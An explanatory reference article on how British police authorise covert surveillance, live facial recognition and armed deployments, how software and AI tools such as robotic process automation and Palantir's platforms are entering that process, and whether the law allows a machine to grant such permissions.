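# Human oversight of automated decision-making in police authorisations for surveillance and armed deployment

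## What do police need permission for, and who decides?

In a police authorisation, a named person decides whether officers may do something intrusive or dangerous, such as secretly watching a suspect, collecting phone records, hiding a microphone in a house or sending out armed officers. The officer who wants to do it writes an application setting out the facts and reasons, and a reviewer grants or refuses it. Depending on the power, the reviewer is a senior officer in the same force, an official at an independent body, or a judge. Software now assembles, drafts and routes many of these applications, and governments want the process to go faster, which raises the question of how much the human decision still contributes. Britain has the fullest public record on the subject. In January 2026 its government announced Police.AI, a national centre for AI in policing, partly to free officers from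 paperwork, according to The Independent's *Number of police officers falls by more than 1,000 in a year*.

### The life of one application

Suppose a detective believes that a man is selling cocaine from his car, and wants a plain-clothes team to follow him for a month to find out who supplies him. The man is imaginary, but the rules are those of the *Covert surveillance and property interference code of practice*, which the British government issues under the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000. Courts can take the code into account when they judge what the police did. (Scotland has a parallel Act and code of its own.)

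Following the man is directed surveillance, the British legal term for covert watching that is done for a specific investigation, is likely to produce private information about somebody, and takes place outside homes and private vehicles. Police still need permission when he is in public, because people talking on a bus, for example, may reasonably expect that nobody is recording them. If a patrol comes across him mid-deal and hides to watch, it needs no authorisation, because there was no practicable time to ask for one. Online, a single search on his name is unlikely to need permission, but monitoring his social media profile probably does. Automated tools that scan the internet for common criminal terminology normally fall outside the rules until somebody enters a particular person's name.

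The detective's written application has to describe the surveillance and its purpose, identify the man, summarise the intelligence, set out what information the team hopes to get, and explain why the operation is necessary and proportionate. The code of practice also requires the detective to present the case in a fair and balanced way and to make all reasonable efforts to take account of information that weakens it. If the tip came from a rival dealer, the application should say so. This duty matters because the person who decides may know little about the case beyond what the applicant has written.

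The application goes to an authorising officer, who for directed surveillance in a police force is a superintendent, four ranks above constable. Nobody else in the force should have to sign it off. The superintendent normally has to belong to the same force as the detective and should not normally be directly involved in the operation. Direct involvement is sometimes unavoidable in small organisations and urgent cases. The force must then highlight the authorisation in its central record and invite the inspector to look at it at the next inspection.

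The superintendent applies two tests, necessity and proportionality. To meet the necessity test, the superintendent must believe the surveillance is necessary on one of the Act's grounds, which include preventing or detecting crime, public safety, public health and collecting tax. Drug dealing fits the crime ground, but the surveillance must also be necessary in the circumstances of this case.

Proportionality is a matter of weighing the intrusion against what the operation could achieve, and it is usually the harder judgement. The superintendent considers:

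- the size and scope of the operation against the gravity of the crime;
- how the chosen methods keep intrusion to the minimum;
- whether this is a reasonable way to get the information, given the alternatives;
- which other methods the team considered or tried, and why they would not do.

A serious offence does not make an operation proportionate by itself, and no operation is proportionate if less intrusive means could reasonably produce the same information. The code of practice gives the example of a man suspected of repeatedly damaging a shop after a dispute with its owner. Preventing crime is a legitimate reason to follow him, but recording his daily routine would probably be disproportionate, because officers could watch the shop openly instead. By contrast, a police car outside the cocaine dealer's house might stop the sales for an afternoon, but it would tell the detective nothing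 about the supplier.

Following him for a month also means watching his partner, his children and anyone else who gets into the car. This is called collateral intrusion, and the application must assess the risk of it and describe any steps to limit it. If the team follows his sister, who is not a suspect, because she might lead them to him, that is intended intrusion, and the superintendent has to consider separately whether watching her is necessary and proportionate. Where an automated system such as an online search engine gathers the information, the superintendent, as authorising officer, should know the system's potential extent and its limitations.

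If the superintendent agrees, the written authorisation lasts three months, even though the detective asked for one month, because the Act fixes the period. The operation is kept to a month by the superintendent's duty to set a review that matches the expected length and to cancel the authorisation once the surveillance is no longer needed. Much of the scrutiny therefore has to happen after the authorisation is signed.

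At a review, the superintendent asks whether the surveillance should continue and whether its scope has changed. If the authorisation covers the man "and his associates", and the team has identified one of them, the superintendent should amend it to name that associate. The superintendent can also end part of the operation at a review, for instance by dropping one subject or one tactic. Reviews should be more frequent when the surveillance is more intrusive.

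If three months is not enough, the detective can apply for a renewal shortly before the authorisation runs out. The superintendent applies the same criteria as for a new request. The renewal application must record how many times the authorisation has already been renewed, what has changed, and what the surveillance has produced so far. Each renewal adds three months, and there is no fixed limit on the number, though repeated renewals without results ought to be hard to justify.

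The superintendent must cancel the authorisation as soon as it no longer meets the criteria, and the officers carrying out the surveillance must report if they think it no longer does. The team then stops as soon as reasonably practicable, and the force records the date. Recording what the surveillance produced and whether it met its objectives is good practice but not required.

The last stage is inspection. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), the British body that approves and inspects the use of covert powers, covers more than 600 public authorities, as Starmer (2025), then prime minister, told Parliament in a written statement. Its inspectors may examine the dealer's file long after the operation has ended. The Commissioner must by law report every year to the prime minister, who lays the report before Parliament, according to IPCO's *Annual Reports*. IPCO's *Publication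 of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s 2023 Annual Report* (2025) gives a total of just under 360,000 authorisations across all covert powers in 2023.

### Who decides what

The superintendent can authorise surveillance of the dealer, but not inside the dealer's house or car. More intrusive methods need a more senior or more independent reviewer, according to IPCO's *The Powers*. The table gives the main cases for police forces.

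| What the police want to do | Who grants it | Approval from outside the force before it starts |
|---|---|---|
| Follow or watch someone covertly in public (directed surveillance) | Superintendent | None |
| Use an informant | Authorising officer in the force | Only in special cases, such as a request that seeks legally privileged material |
| Keep an undercover officer in place for more than 12 months | The force | Judicial Commissioner |
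| Obtain communications data | Trained IPCO staff | The IPCO decision is itself independent; a Judicial Commissioner must also approve attempts to identify a journalist's source |
| Listen or watch inside a home or private vehicle (intrusive surveillance) | Chief constable | Judicial Commissioner |

Communications data is the who, when, where and how of a call or message, but not its content. If the detective wants to know whom the dealer rings each evening, the request goes to IPCO's Authorisations Team, and the superintendent has no say. The team's members decide under powers that the Commissioner delegates to them, as IPCO's *Authorisations* explains. Each member must be satisfied that the request is lawful, necessary and proportionate.

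Putting a microphone in the dealer's car falls under the "double lock". A chief constable must first believe that the surveillance is proportionate and necessary, which for the police normally means necessary to prevent or detect serious crime. A Judicial Commissioner, a serving or retired senior judge at IPCO, then reviews those conclusions and can ask for more information before deciding. The authorisation does not take effect until written notice of the judge's approval reaches the chief constable's office.

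A small change in equipment can turn directed surveillance into intrusive surveillance. An observation post across the street with a limited view into the dealer's front room is directed surveillance. If officers fit a zoom lens that consistently gives as good a picture as a camera inside the room, the code of practice treats the surveillance as intrusive, and the decision moves from a superintendent to a chief constable and a judge. A tracker that reports only the location of the dealer's car does not count as intrusive. Whoever drafts the application has to classify the surveillance correctly, because that determines who reads it.

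Local councils work under a stricter rule than the police for directed surveillance, the less intrusive power. A council in England or Wales that wants to follow a suspected benefit cheat needs approval from its own authorising officer and then a magistrate, and the suspected offence must generally carry at least six months' imprisonment. So Parliament has decided that an outside check is workable for councils, but has not imposed one on police forces.

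The rules for surveillance have an urgent route for cases, such as a kidnapping, where the usual process could take too long. A case counts as urgent only if waiting for the authorising officer would be likely to endanger life or jeopardise the investigation, and not if the police caused the delay themselves. For directed surveillance, the superintendent can then give permission orally, or a more junior officer designated for urgent cases can give it in writing. Either kind of permission lapses after 72 hours unless it is renewed. The applicant afterwards records who the subjects were, what the surveillance was, and why it could not wait.

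Urgent intrusive surveillance also starts as soon as the chief constable authorises it, with notice to a Judicial Commissioner. The Commissioner reviews the authorisation afterwards and can quash it if there were no grounds for treating the case as urgent. The chief constable must then immediately order the team to stop. This second check cannot prevent any intrusion that happens before the Commissioner acts.

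### Live facial recognition

Live facial recognition compares faces from a camera feed with a watchlist of wanted or vulnerable people and alerts officers to possible matches. Police use it openly, with signs, so the covert surveillance rules do not apply. Permission is instead covered by guidance from the College of Policing, the professional body for policing in England and Wales. Under the version current in May 2024, an officer of at least superintendent rank should authorise each deployment in writing, and forces should use the technology only when less intrusive methods would not viably achieve the aim.

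In urgent cases, such as an imminent threat to life or a brief chance to act on intelligence, an inspector can authorise the deployment. The inspector must tell a superintendent as soon as practicable, and the superintendent decides whether the deployment continues, changes or stops. If the police find a further use for the cameras after the deployment is authorised, the authorising officer must revise the authorisation and consider whether the new purpose is lawful, strictly necessary and proportionate.

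Humans make two decisions in this process. A superintendent decides beforehand whether to switch the system on. The software then gives each comparison a similarity score, and trained staff decide whether each alert about a possible match warrants any action. The Independent reported that the plans ministers announced in January 2026 include facial recognition vans across the country, so both decisions will become more frequent.

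### Sending armed officers

Most British police officers do not carry guns, so a commander must decide whether to send armed ones. Commanders may send authorised firearms officers, who are specially selected and trained, if there is "reason to suppose" that the officers may have to protect themselves or others from someone who has a firearm or other potentially lethal weapon, or who is otherwise dangerous enough to warrant sending them. According to the College of Policing's *Deployment of authorised firearms officers (AFOs)* (2013, updated 2023), this requires far less knowledge of a threat than firing a weapon would. Commanders may also deploy armed officers as a contingency in a specific operation, or to destroy a dangerous or suffering animal.

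A strategic firearms commander must authorise every planned armed operation in advance. The tactical firearms commander, who holds the lower role, writes the plan after consulting a specialist adviser. The strategic commander reviews the plan before giving authority, and sets limits on tactics where appropriate.

In an emergency, approval can come after deployment. When a caller reports a man with a gun at a station, for example, the tactical commander can send armed officers immediately and inform the strategic commander as soon as practicable. The strategic commander, if in a position to take command, then ratifies or rescinds the decision. Armed officers who come across a threat themselves can act without asking if delay would put people at risk, but must tell the control room as soon as they can. Commanders have to keep reviewing whether armed officers are still needed. They record their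 reasoning with the national decision model, a standard police framework for making and documenting decisions, which the College of Policing's *Armed deployment* (2013) prescribes for these situations.

The dealer's case could involve both systems. If the detective learns that the dealer carries a pistol, the superintendent's authorisation still covers following him, but a firearms commander decides separately whether to arm the team. Under the national standard for armed surveillance, every surveillance officer in the team must then be armed.

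The 43 police forces of England and Wales carried out 17,249 firearms operations in the year to March 2025, according to the Home Office's *Police use of firearms statistics, April 2024 to March 2025* (2025). That was 2% fewer than the year before and well below the 20,192 in the year to March 2019. Police fired at people in four incidents. In the following year they shot four people dead in three incidents, according to *Fatal shootings*, published by the police watchdog, the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC). The Home Office total is a good measure of how often armed officers deploy, but it leaves out operations in which commanders stood officers down before deployment, and the statistics do not report requests that a commander turned down.

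### The American pattern

In the United States the usual reviewer is a judge. The Fourth Amendment allows a warrant only on probable cause, with a sworn statement in support and a particular description of the place to search and the people or things to seize. A judge or magistrate with no stake in the investigation decides whether the facts in the police officer's affidavit are enough. If the affidavit contains a false statement, a court can exclude the evidence. The American rule doesn't cover the same activities as the British one. American officers could generally follow the dealer's car along public roads without a warrant, because *United States v. Knotts* (1983) held that a driver has no reasonable expectation of privacy in those movements. Attaching a GPS tracker to the car is a search under *United States v. Jones* (2012), and *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) generally requires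 a warrant for a week or more of a phone's past location records. Wiretaps need a special court order, which lasts at most 30 days, and the police must explain why ordinary methods have failed or would fail. Officers can also act without a warrant in an emergency. American law has no general counterpart to the British firearms authority, because American police carry guns routinely.

### What the approval step is for

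Approval requires a second person to consider an officer's proposed action before it happens. That person's independence varies a great deal. The superintendent answers to the same chief constable as the detective, while IPCO's staff, a Judicial Commissioner and an American magistrate do not. Approval also produces a record, made at the time, of what the police knew and why they thought the intrusion was justified. Without that record, an inspector or a court would have to rely on explanations that officers gave after they knew the outcome. Finally, approval makes a particular person answerable for the decision. Police forces may have to justify granting an authorisation, or failing to seek one, against the code of practice, and that starts with the person named on the decision.

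When a review is due, support staff can do the research and prepare the papers, but the officer who gave the permission remains responsible for the review itself.

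## Which parts of the approval process are automated today?

Software now routes applications, gathers records about suspects and summarises evidence, which is part of the work that support staff do for the officer who decides. Public documents do not show software advising a British authorising officer whether to grant an authorisation, or granting one itself. Most public information comes from vendors' brochures, police statements and documents that journalists obtained, so the evidence is better for some steps than others.

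| Step | What software does | Public evidence of use in police authorisations |
|---|---|---|
| Handling the form | Routes applications and logs decisions | Good: several products are on the market and in use |
| Gathering facts | Brings together records from many databases | Police use it in investigations; nothing public ties it to particular applications |
| Summarising and drafting | Condenses, translates or writes text | Police use it for evidence and case files; nothing public on covert applications |
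| Ranking by urgency | Puts a queue in order | Only in other police work |
| Recommending a decision | Suggests granting or refusing | None |
| Granting | Gives permission without a person | None |

### Handling the form

An application for directed surveillance usually goes through a case-management system. Altia, a Glasgow software company, sells one called ACOS to police in Britain and abroad. Its nine modules cover surveillance, undercover work, informants and communications data, among other things. In the intelligence module, a configurable workflow sends each record through the force's own chain of command and keeps an audit trail of who received it. Users see only the data their rank and security clearance allow.

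Ministry of Justice staff use a rival product to apply for permission to watch someone or recruit an informant, according to Ctrl O's *LinkSpace for Covert Case Management*. The system keeps a full record of each request. Police forces can buy directly from Ctrl O through a national purchasing framework. The company advertises that it can update the workflow within hours or days when the law changes, even if hundreds or thousands of cases are affected, but a wrong setting could spread just as fast.

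Neither vendor mentions AI. Systems like these follow fixed rules, which can check that the proportionality box contains text without checking that the text makes sense.

The University of Oxford's *United Kingdom*, part of an atlas of AI in criminal justice, reports that Bedfordshire Police uses robotic process automation for "requests for authority", including those for armed deployment and directed surveillance. A process that took four hours per request now takes one minute. The College of Policing's *Robotic process automation* describes the technology as automating repetitive, rule-based tasks. Typical tasks are copying details from one system to another and finding errors. West Midlands Police, for example, used up to seven bots to remove 299,000 duplicate records of people, according to the *Policing Productivity Review*, a national review from 2023.

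This is the most direct public evidence of automation in the approvals this reference covers, but it is thin. The atlas does not explain what the bot does, and no account from the force is readily available. The atlas mentions a chief officer's authorisation, although a superintendent can authorise directed surveillance, so its description may be imprecise in other ways too. Nobody can read an application and assess necessity and proportionality in a minute, so the figure probably covers only the preparation of the papers. Even then, a bot that copies only the fields it was told to copy could miss something that a person spending four hours on the file might notice, such as that the tip came from a rival dealer, which the applicant has a duty to disclose.

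Other forces may soon follow Bedfordshire. The Home Office has spent £10.1 million helping 27 forces use robotic process automation, according to its factsheet *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), and wants every force to be able to use it by the end of this Parliament. The factsheet does not list authorisations among the uses.

### Gathering the facts

Before a detective can write that a man is selling cocaine, somebody has to search crime reports, intelligence records and perhaps the contents of seized phones. This information is often stored in separate places. Mark Rowley, commissioner of London's Metropolitan Police, has complained that his force alone has 2,200 datasets in more than 600 systems, according to Computer Weekly's *Inside police plans to share intelligence and crime data across the UK* (2026).

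Nectar is the main British attempt to join such records up. Bedfordshire Police leads the pilot and bought the platform from Palantir, an American data-analysis company. The platform runs on Foundry, the Palantir product behind the health service's federated data platform in England, and combines a force's existing data in a single view. Investigators can use it to profile a person, or to analyse and translate the contents of a phone. One application, Project Retrace, uses data from seized phones to map where a person has been. Bedfordshire Police would not tell Computer Weekly how it works.

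Project Retrace matters for the approval system because it could partly replace surveillance. A team that wants to follow a man for a month needs a superintendent's authorisation. Mapping where he went last month from data the police already hold is not covert surveillance, so data protection law governs it instead. Palantir says in its defence that its software uses only data the customer can already access, and that the customer controls how it is used. This is a fair answer to the charge that Nectar collects new information, but it leaves open whether combining existing information is itself intrusive.

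The data can be very sensitive. Wilding and Milmo reported in *UK police working with controversial tech giant Palantir on real-time surveillance network* that the planned network would include health records, political opinions, and personal details of children, victims and witnesses. Internal Bedfordshire memos obtained by Computer Weekly record a "medium risk" that the system will process personal data for purposes that are neither necessary nor proportionate. In 2025, one database that feeds the system held more than 1,000 records on people who had not been charged with a crime.

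The force credits the pilot with trebling the number of domestic violence disclosures, and says a panel of police officials and academics scrutinises its use of AI. It had earlier told Liberty Investigates, for *Rape victims could have health data and sexual history trawled*, that Nectar was at "very early stages" in such work. Accenture, a consultancy with a global partnership with Palantir, is carrying out part of the audit. The force is also doing its own evaluation of the project, so there is still no fully independent assessment.

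No public document shows Nectar filling in a surveillance application. But an application must summarise the intelligence, and Nectar is an obvious place for a detective with access to look for it. An officer who acts on what the system shows must still check it against the case files, as The Spectator Australia noted in a 2026 article on the force. How often officers do this is unknown.

Use of Nectar has spread and then shrunk. Cambridgeshire and Hertfordshire have access through Bedfordshire. The East Midlands Special Operations Unit, which serves five forces, started its own Home Office-funded pilot in 2025. Amin (2026), in *Revealed*, reports that the unit decided in September 2026 not to take it forward, and counts 12 of the 43 forces in England and Wales as having been involved.

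### Summarising and drafting

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, generate text from patterns in their training data and the material a user supplies. Police use them mostly to summarise and translate text. The East Midlands Regional Organised Crime Unit (ROCU) listed both among the functions of its Nectar pilot in a statement on the ROCU network's website. The Home Office counts summarising case files and filling in forms among the most promising police uses of AI. In 2026–27 it is paying for up to ten forces to trial tools that sort and summarise digital evidence, and it wants every force to have them in 2027.

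Some officers have used general-purpose chatbots without waiting for a national programme. *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (Police Professional, August 2026) reports that West Midlands Police relied on Microsoft Copilot output describing disorder at a football match that never took place. The article is about an instruction to pause the use of AI in court cases, and it is unclear whether the pause also covers surveillance applications.

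American police have gone further with drafting. Draft One, made by the police equipment company Axon, writes a first version of an officer's report. Criminal Legal News' *Generative Suspicion* (2025) reports that Axon makes officers acknowledge that AI generated the draft, but the final report need not mention it. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, admitted that they had "no way to search for these on our end". If such a report later supports a warrant application, the judge may be unable to tell that AI wrote the first draft.

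In November 2025 a federal judge criticised immigration agents in the Chicago area for using AI to write use-of-force reports, according to Associated Press' *Judge warns of AI-written immigration use-of-force reports* (2025). The National Center for State Courts' *Assessing digital & AI evidence in warrant applications* gives American judges guidance on AI-generated information in warrant applications, such as a facial recognition match, partly because judges often have to decide these applications quickly. There is little evidence that American police also use AI to write the applications themselves. The Indiana Lawyer's *Detectives test out a potential crime-fighting partner* reports that 35 agencies are in the early stages of adopting Longeye, but it is a tool for working through evidence.

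In Britain, too, no public document shows a language model writing a covert application. An officer could easily use a model this way, since most of the form is prose and some officers already have Copilot on their computers. An audit trail that records who submitted the form would not necessarily show whether a model helped write it.

### Ranking, recommending and granting

No force is publicly known to use software to rank authorisation applications by urgency, but police do use it to rank other work. *Robotic Process Automation*, an article in a police science magazine, describes a system that prioritises safeguarding cases in under four hours, a task that had taken staff more than 48. The number of vulnerable children identified rose by 150%. A 2024 Police Foundation survey of nine forces, cited by the University of Oxford, lists "risk management of warrants" among the uses of AI that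 forces had adopted or were considering. The phrase could refer to ranking outstanding arrest warrants, which would be unrelated to approvals.

The Metropolitan Police planned to automate something closer to the work behind an application. In a letter to the deputy mayor, *Unified Operational Analytics Procurement*, the force's deputy commissioner, Jukes (2026), explained that searching 50 intelligence reports for about 50 named people can currently take ten staff eight hours. With an automated search that rates the results red, amber or green by risk, one person would do it in an hour. That leaves a little over a minute per report, so the time saving depends on staff trusting the ratings for most reports and reading closely only those the software flags.

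A red label can influence a superintendent's decision without recommending approval. A superintendent who sees that the system rated a man high-risk knows what the evidence is supposed to show before reading any of it. British police have used such scores for other decisions. From 2015 to 2021, Durham Constabulary used the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which sorted arrested people into low, medium and high risk of reoffending based on 34 facts about them, including age and postcode. Only people rated low or medium risk could join a programme that let them avoid a charge if they completed it. Critics found that the tool overestimated the risk of reoffending. No comparable score for surveillance or firearms applications has become public.

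There is no public record of software granting an authorisation on its own. The assistant chief constable in charge of the East Midlands pilot promised "a real person always in the decision-making loop", according to ROCU, and Bedfordshire's fast requests still need an officer's authorisation. Because police disclose so little about covert work, the lack of a public record is weak evidence that software never makes the decision. It is somewhat stronger here because the rules name the rank that must decide and inspectors can later ask to see the file, so a force that let software decide would have to hide this from IPCO as well as from journalists.

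### The push for speed

Ministers want police to adopt AI quickly, mainly through a centre called Police.AI, which the Home Office now spells PoliceAI. The centre launched in June 2026 with £75 million over three years, according to the Home Office's *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime*. It is part of a £141 million package for AI and automation, which also pays for 40 more facial recognition vans and a national facial recognition system. The College of Policing hosts the centre until a planned National Police Service can take it over.

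Police.AI will test models for accuracy and bias and help forces buy and adopt them. Chief constables will still make the ethical judgements about whether a force should use a tool and the operational decisions about what a model produces. A chief constable who wanted AI to help prepare surveillance applications could therefore get advice from Police.AI but would not need its permission.

Officials have attached several large numbers to this programme:

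- Sarah Jones, the policing minister, said Police.AI would free up the equivalent of 3,000 extra officers. The launch announcement gives no calculation.
- The Home Office estimates that software for redacting video and audio could save 1 million hours a year if all 43 forces used it. Its factsheet puts the saving from redaction tools and related processes at 550 full-time posts, which is roughly the same amount of work.
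- The office of the police's Chief Scientific Adviser estimated in 2023 that spreading existing innovations nationally could save up to 15 million hours a year.

The last figure shows how uncertain such estimates can be. Forces had reported 64 projects that together saved 347,656 hours a year, and multiplying that by 43 forces gives about 15 million. This assumes that every project would save as many hours in every force as it did in the force that chose to try it first, and that no force already had it. The *Policing Productivity Review* itself warned that the estimate glosses over the difficulty of national adoption. The National Police Chiefs' Council then published the number under a headline with no such caution, *Better investing in science and technology would free up 15 million hours*.

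None of these estimates separates out the time saved on authorisations. They matter for approvals mostly because the people who write applications face the same pressure. The centre's first-year priorities include assistants for case files and wider use of Copilot, both of which could affect what a superintendent reads.

### The Metropolitan Police and Palantir

The Metropolitan Police, Britain's largest force, has had the most public argument over this kind of software. In October 2025 it started a pilot with Palantir to find misconduct among its own staff. The system combines data on more than 50,000 people from about 90 sources, including sickness records and complaints, according to Computer Weekly's *Met Palantir pilot* (2026).

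Within a week of the pilot starting, two officers were under arrest and the force was assessing 98 others for misconduct. Jukes called the system "game changing" and wrote that it had uncovered 7,000 anomalies that might indicate error or manipulation. The letter does not include the number that had an innocent explanation, which is needed to judge the tool. The Police Federation, which represents rank-and-file officers, objected to "automated suspicion", according to City AM's *Met Police eyes Palantir to speed crime probes*.

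The force's risk assessment recorded that logging of who accessed the system was "planned but not yet in place". It is a poor sign that a pilot aimed at integrity began without access logs, which are the sort of record an inspector would need to reconstruct how a reviewer used a system like this. In the same assessment, the force dismissed consulting staff as unnecessary. Its data protection officer later recommended telling staff what was happening.

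The force then wanted a much larger contract with Palantir, worth about £25 million a year for two years, to automate intelligence analysis in criminal investigations. In May 2026 Kaya Comer-Schwartz, the deputy mayor for policing, refused to approve it. According to the London Assembly's *Questions over “clear and serious breach” of procurement rules* (2026), she said the force had committed a "clear and serious breach" of procurement rules by seriously considering only one supplier, and had failed to show value for money. The mayor, Sadiq Khan, also objected to spending public money on firms that act against London's values. By June Palantir was preparing to sue.

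Jukes replied that the force had broken no law and that the dispute was about an internal scheme for delegating decisions. A desk-based search of approved suppliers had found only one that met the specification. The system would have saved £75.5 million over two years, by the force's forecast, and spared about 500 front-line posts by cutting office work. It would also have replaced much of the copying and pasting and the Word and Excel decision logs that the force says its intelligence operations still rely on.

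The refusal was based on how the force had bought the system, and did not settle whether automated intelligence analysis is accurate enough to support decisions about surveillance. The force still wants to buy such a system. The mayor's office let the force keep its misconduct pilot for another year, and Palantir's British head, Louis Mosley, told the London Assembly on 2 December 2026 that the pilot was still running (Jaffer, 2026, *Low public trust in Met police AI*).

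### Why outsiders know so little

Police forces often refuse to confirm which companies they use. After Leicestershire Police removed details of a contract with Palantir worth more than £800,000, campaigners asked the other forces whether they had one too. Three quarters would not answer, according to Colbert (2025), in *UK police forces dodge questions on Palantir*. The left-wing news site The Canary gave the figure as 35 of 45 forces, which cited exemptions for national security and law enforcement. It added that recent rulings by the Information Commissioner, who enforces freedom of information law, have weakened those grounds, at least for refusing to say whether a contract exists.

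Police have reasons for keeping some details of these systems secret. Five forces use Prometheus, a system for analysing seized devices in child abuse investigations, and the National Police Chiefs' Council will not name them. Kate Fisher-Stevens, who runs the council's data office, told Computer Weekly that naming them would influence criminals' tactics and harm efforts to intercept abuse. The East Midlands unit kept the operational benefits of its pilot confidential because of the nature of the work. These are serious arguments for secrecy about methods and targets, since a suspect who knows what police can recover from a phone may stop carrying one. They are much weaker for facts such as how many applications a bot prepares or how often it makes mistakes, which would not help a drug dealer.

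The official remedy so far has been the voluntary Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a government template on which public bodies describe an algorithmic tool and how they use it. All 43 forces in England and Wales signed up to it in 2023. Anna Cardoso of the rights group Liberty told the London Assembly in December 2026 that very few were using it, as Jaffer reported. By contrast, the research project Probable Futures has mapped more than 70 AI tools in use across England and Wales, according to Cardoso (2026) in *Police use of AI*.

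Police.AI is supposed to improve disclosure with a public registry, and the Home Office promised a first version by autumn 2026. Each entry should cover what a tool does, why the force uses it, and how the force manages the risks. The government expects every chief constable to fill it in and says it will act if they don't. But it also expects the disclosure rules to match the exemptions in freedom of information law. Forces cited those exemptions when they refused to discuss Palantir, so the registry could be complete under its own rules and still omit the software used in applications for covert surveillance.

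## Can the law let a machine give the permission?

British law almost certainly prevents software from authorising covert surveillance, because the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 makes authorisation depend on what a person believes. Section 28 allows a superintendent to have a suspected drug dealer followed, for example, but a person "shall not grant an authorisation" for this kind of directed surveillance "unless he believes" that it is necessary on one of the listed grounds and proportionate to its aim. The Act uses the same verb for intrusive surveillance, the use of informants, and permission for an informant to commit crimes.

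### The duty to believe

Belief is a state of mind. Software that checks an application against a list of criteria and labels it "proportionate" does not, in ordinary English, believe that it is. Some philosophers would disagree, but a court would not have to settle the question, because section 30 gives the power to "individuals" who hold an office, rank or position that ministers have prescribed. In British statutes "individual" normally means a human being, whereas "person" can include a company, and computers do not hold police ranks. The UK Supreme Court used similar reasoning in *Thaler v Comptroller-General* (2023), when it held that an AI system could not be an "inventor" because under the Patents Act an inventor must be a natural person. No British court appears to have ruled on a surveillance authorisation that software granted.

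Section 28 requires a superintendent to believe that the particular surveillance is proportionate to what it is meant to achieve, and an authorisation covers only the conduct and circumstances it describes. A force might try to satisfy the Act by having a superintendent test a system on hundreds of old cases and conclude that any application it passes is necessary and proportionate. That would be a belief about the system, and a superintendent who has never seen the dealer's file has not weighed the intrusion on the dealer's children against the chance of identifying his supplier.

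It is harder to rule out a superintendent who opens the application, sees that the software recommends granting it, trusts the recommendation and signs. This superintendent does hold the belief that section 28 requires. The section sets no minimum reading time and does not mention reasonable grounds. General public law also requires officials to consider relevant matters, reach a rational conclusion and not hand their discretion to someone else. But a court can enforce those duties only if there is evidence of how the superintendent reached the decision, and a signed form looks much the same whether the superintendent assessed the application or relied on the software.

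Parliament has set stricter requirements elsewhere in the same part of the Act. An official who authorises an informant to commit crimes must consider whether non-criminal conduct could reasonably achieve the same aim. If the informant is under 18, the official must also have considered a risk assessment that covers physical injury and psychological distress. A similar clause could require the superintendent to consider the evidence behind an ordinary surveillance application, not only a summary of it.

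Section 27 makes surveillance "lawful for all purposes" when an authorisation covers it. A force without a valid authorisation lacks that protection if the person it watched brings a human rights claim before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about covert powers. The tribunal examines individual authorisations closely. In a case it heard in January 2026, two people challenged Avon and Somerset Constabulary over a camera and microphone on the back of a neighbour's house, for which a constable had sought authority in 2021. Under an earlier judgment about a council, which the research project GUARDINT has put online, the belief that counts is that of "the person granting" the authorisation.

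### When a computer may decide

Parliament can expressly allow computers to take official decisions. Section 2 of the *Social Security Act 1998* lets a computer make any decision that falls to the minister under a list of benefits laws, provided that an officer is responsible for the computer's operation. Parliament has extended the list several times, including to universal credit and the new state pension. The surveillance Act, passed two years after the 1998 Act, has no such clause. Lawyers are cautious about drawing conclusions from an omission like this, because the drafters of section 2 may only have wanted to remove doubt, but here the omission supports what the word "believes" already suggests.

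Even with this power, the benefits department has said that it does not make automated decisions and that automation replaces only rules-based processing steps. *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021), by the law reform charity JUSTICE, records this position but finds that automation was often leading to significant errors in decisions. A police force that automates the preparation of an application and leaves the signature to a superintendent could have the same problem.

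An official who leaves a decision to software without an express power to do so risks acting unlawfully, according to *Good decision making*, an article in the barristers' magazine *Counsel*. The official may have delegated authority without permission, or may have fettered a discretion, which means using a rigid rule to fix the outcome in advance instead of considering the case.

An Australian tax dispute tested whether a decision requires any thought. Joseph Pintarich owed about A$1.16 million, of which about A$335,000 was interest, and his accountant asked the tax office to cancel the interest. An official typed some details into a computer template. The resulting letter stated that the office agreed to accept A$839,115.43, including interest, by 30 January 2015. The official did not read the letter before it went out. Pintarich relied on the letter, borrowed money and paid on time, but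 the tax office later refused to cancel more than a small part of the interest.

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia held by two to one that the letter was not a decision about the interest. The majority reasoned that making a decision generally involves reaching a conclusion through a mental process and then expressing it in an outward act. The official had issued the letter without reaching a conclusion about the interest, and he wrongly thought he lacked the authority to cancel so much. The majority reached this result even though they agreed with Pintarich about the letter's natural meaning.

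Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the expectation that a human being reaches a conclusion first "may be rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", since Australian departments already used automated systems for bulk decisions and at least one statute let computer programs decide for an agency. He also worried that officials could disown letters their computers sent out by saying the letters did not match what they had in mind. The High Court refused to hear a further appeal because it had insufficient prospects of success (The Tax Institute, 2018).

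*Pintarich* does not bind British courts, and the majority accepted that their general statement might not suit every issue. Their reasoning hurt the taxpayer in that case, but it would help the suspect in a surveillance case, because there would be no authorisation if a superintendent clicked through a computer-generated one without considering it. On Kerr's approach there would be an authorisation, but a court could set it aside because nobody held the belief that section 28 requires.

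Either way, the suspect would have to prove what happened. The majority in *Pintarich* said that a person who claims an official letter does not reflect a real conclusion would usually need evidence. In that case, the official testified that he had not read the letter. A superintendent would have less reason to volunteer such evidence, because it would expose the force to a claim.

### Solely automated decisions under data protection law

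Data protection law applies to police decisions even where no statute names the person who must take them. Article 11 of the EU's 2016 Law Enforcement Directive requires member states to prohibit a decision based solely on automated processing if it has an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affects them, unless EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards. These must include at least the right to obtain human intervention. Article 11 also restricts the use of sensitive data, such as ethnicity, health or biometric data, in these decisions, and bans profiling that leads to discrimination on such grounds. Profiling here means the automated evaluation of a person, for example to predict their behaviour or movements.

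Britain wrote the directive into Part 3 of the *Data Protection Act 2018*, which covers police work. Under the Act as first passed, police could take a solely automated decision with a significant adverse effect only if the law required or authorised it. They had to tell the person affected in writing as soon as reasonably practicable, and that person then had one month to ask them to reconsider.

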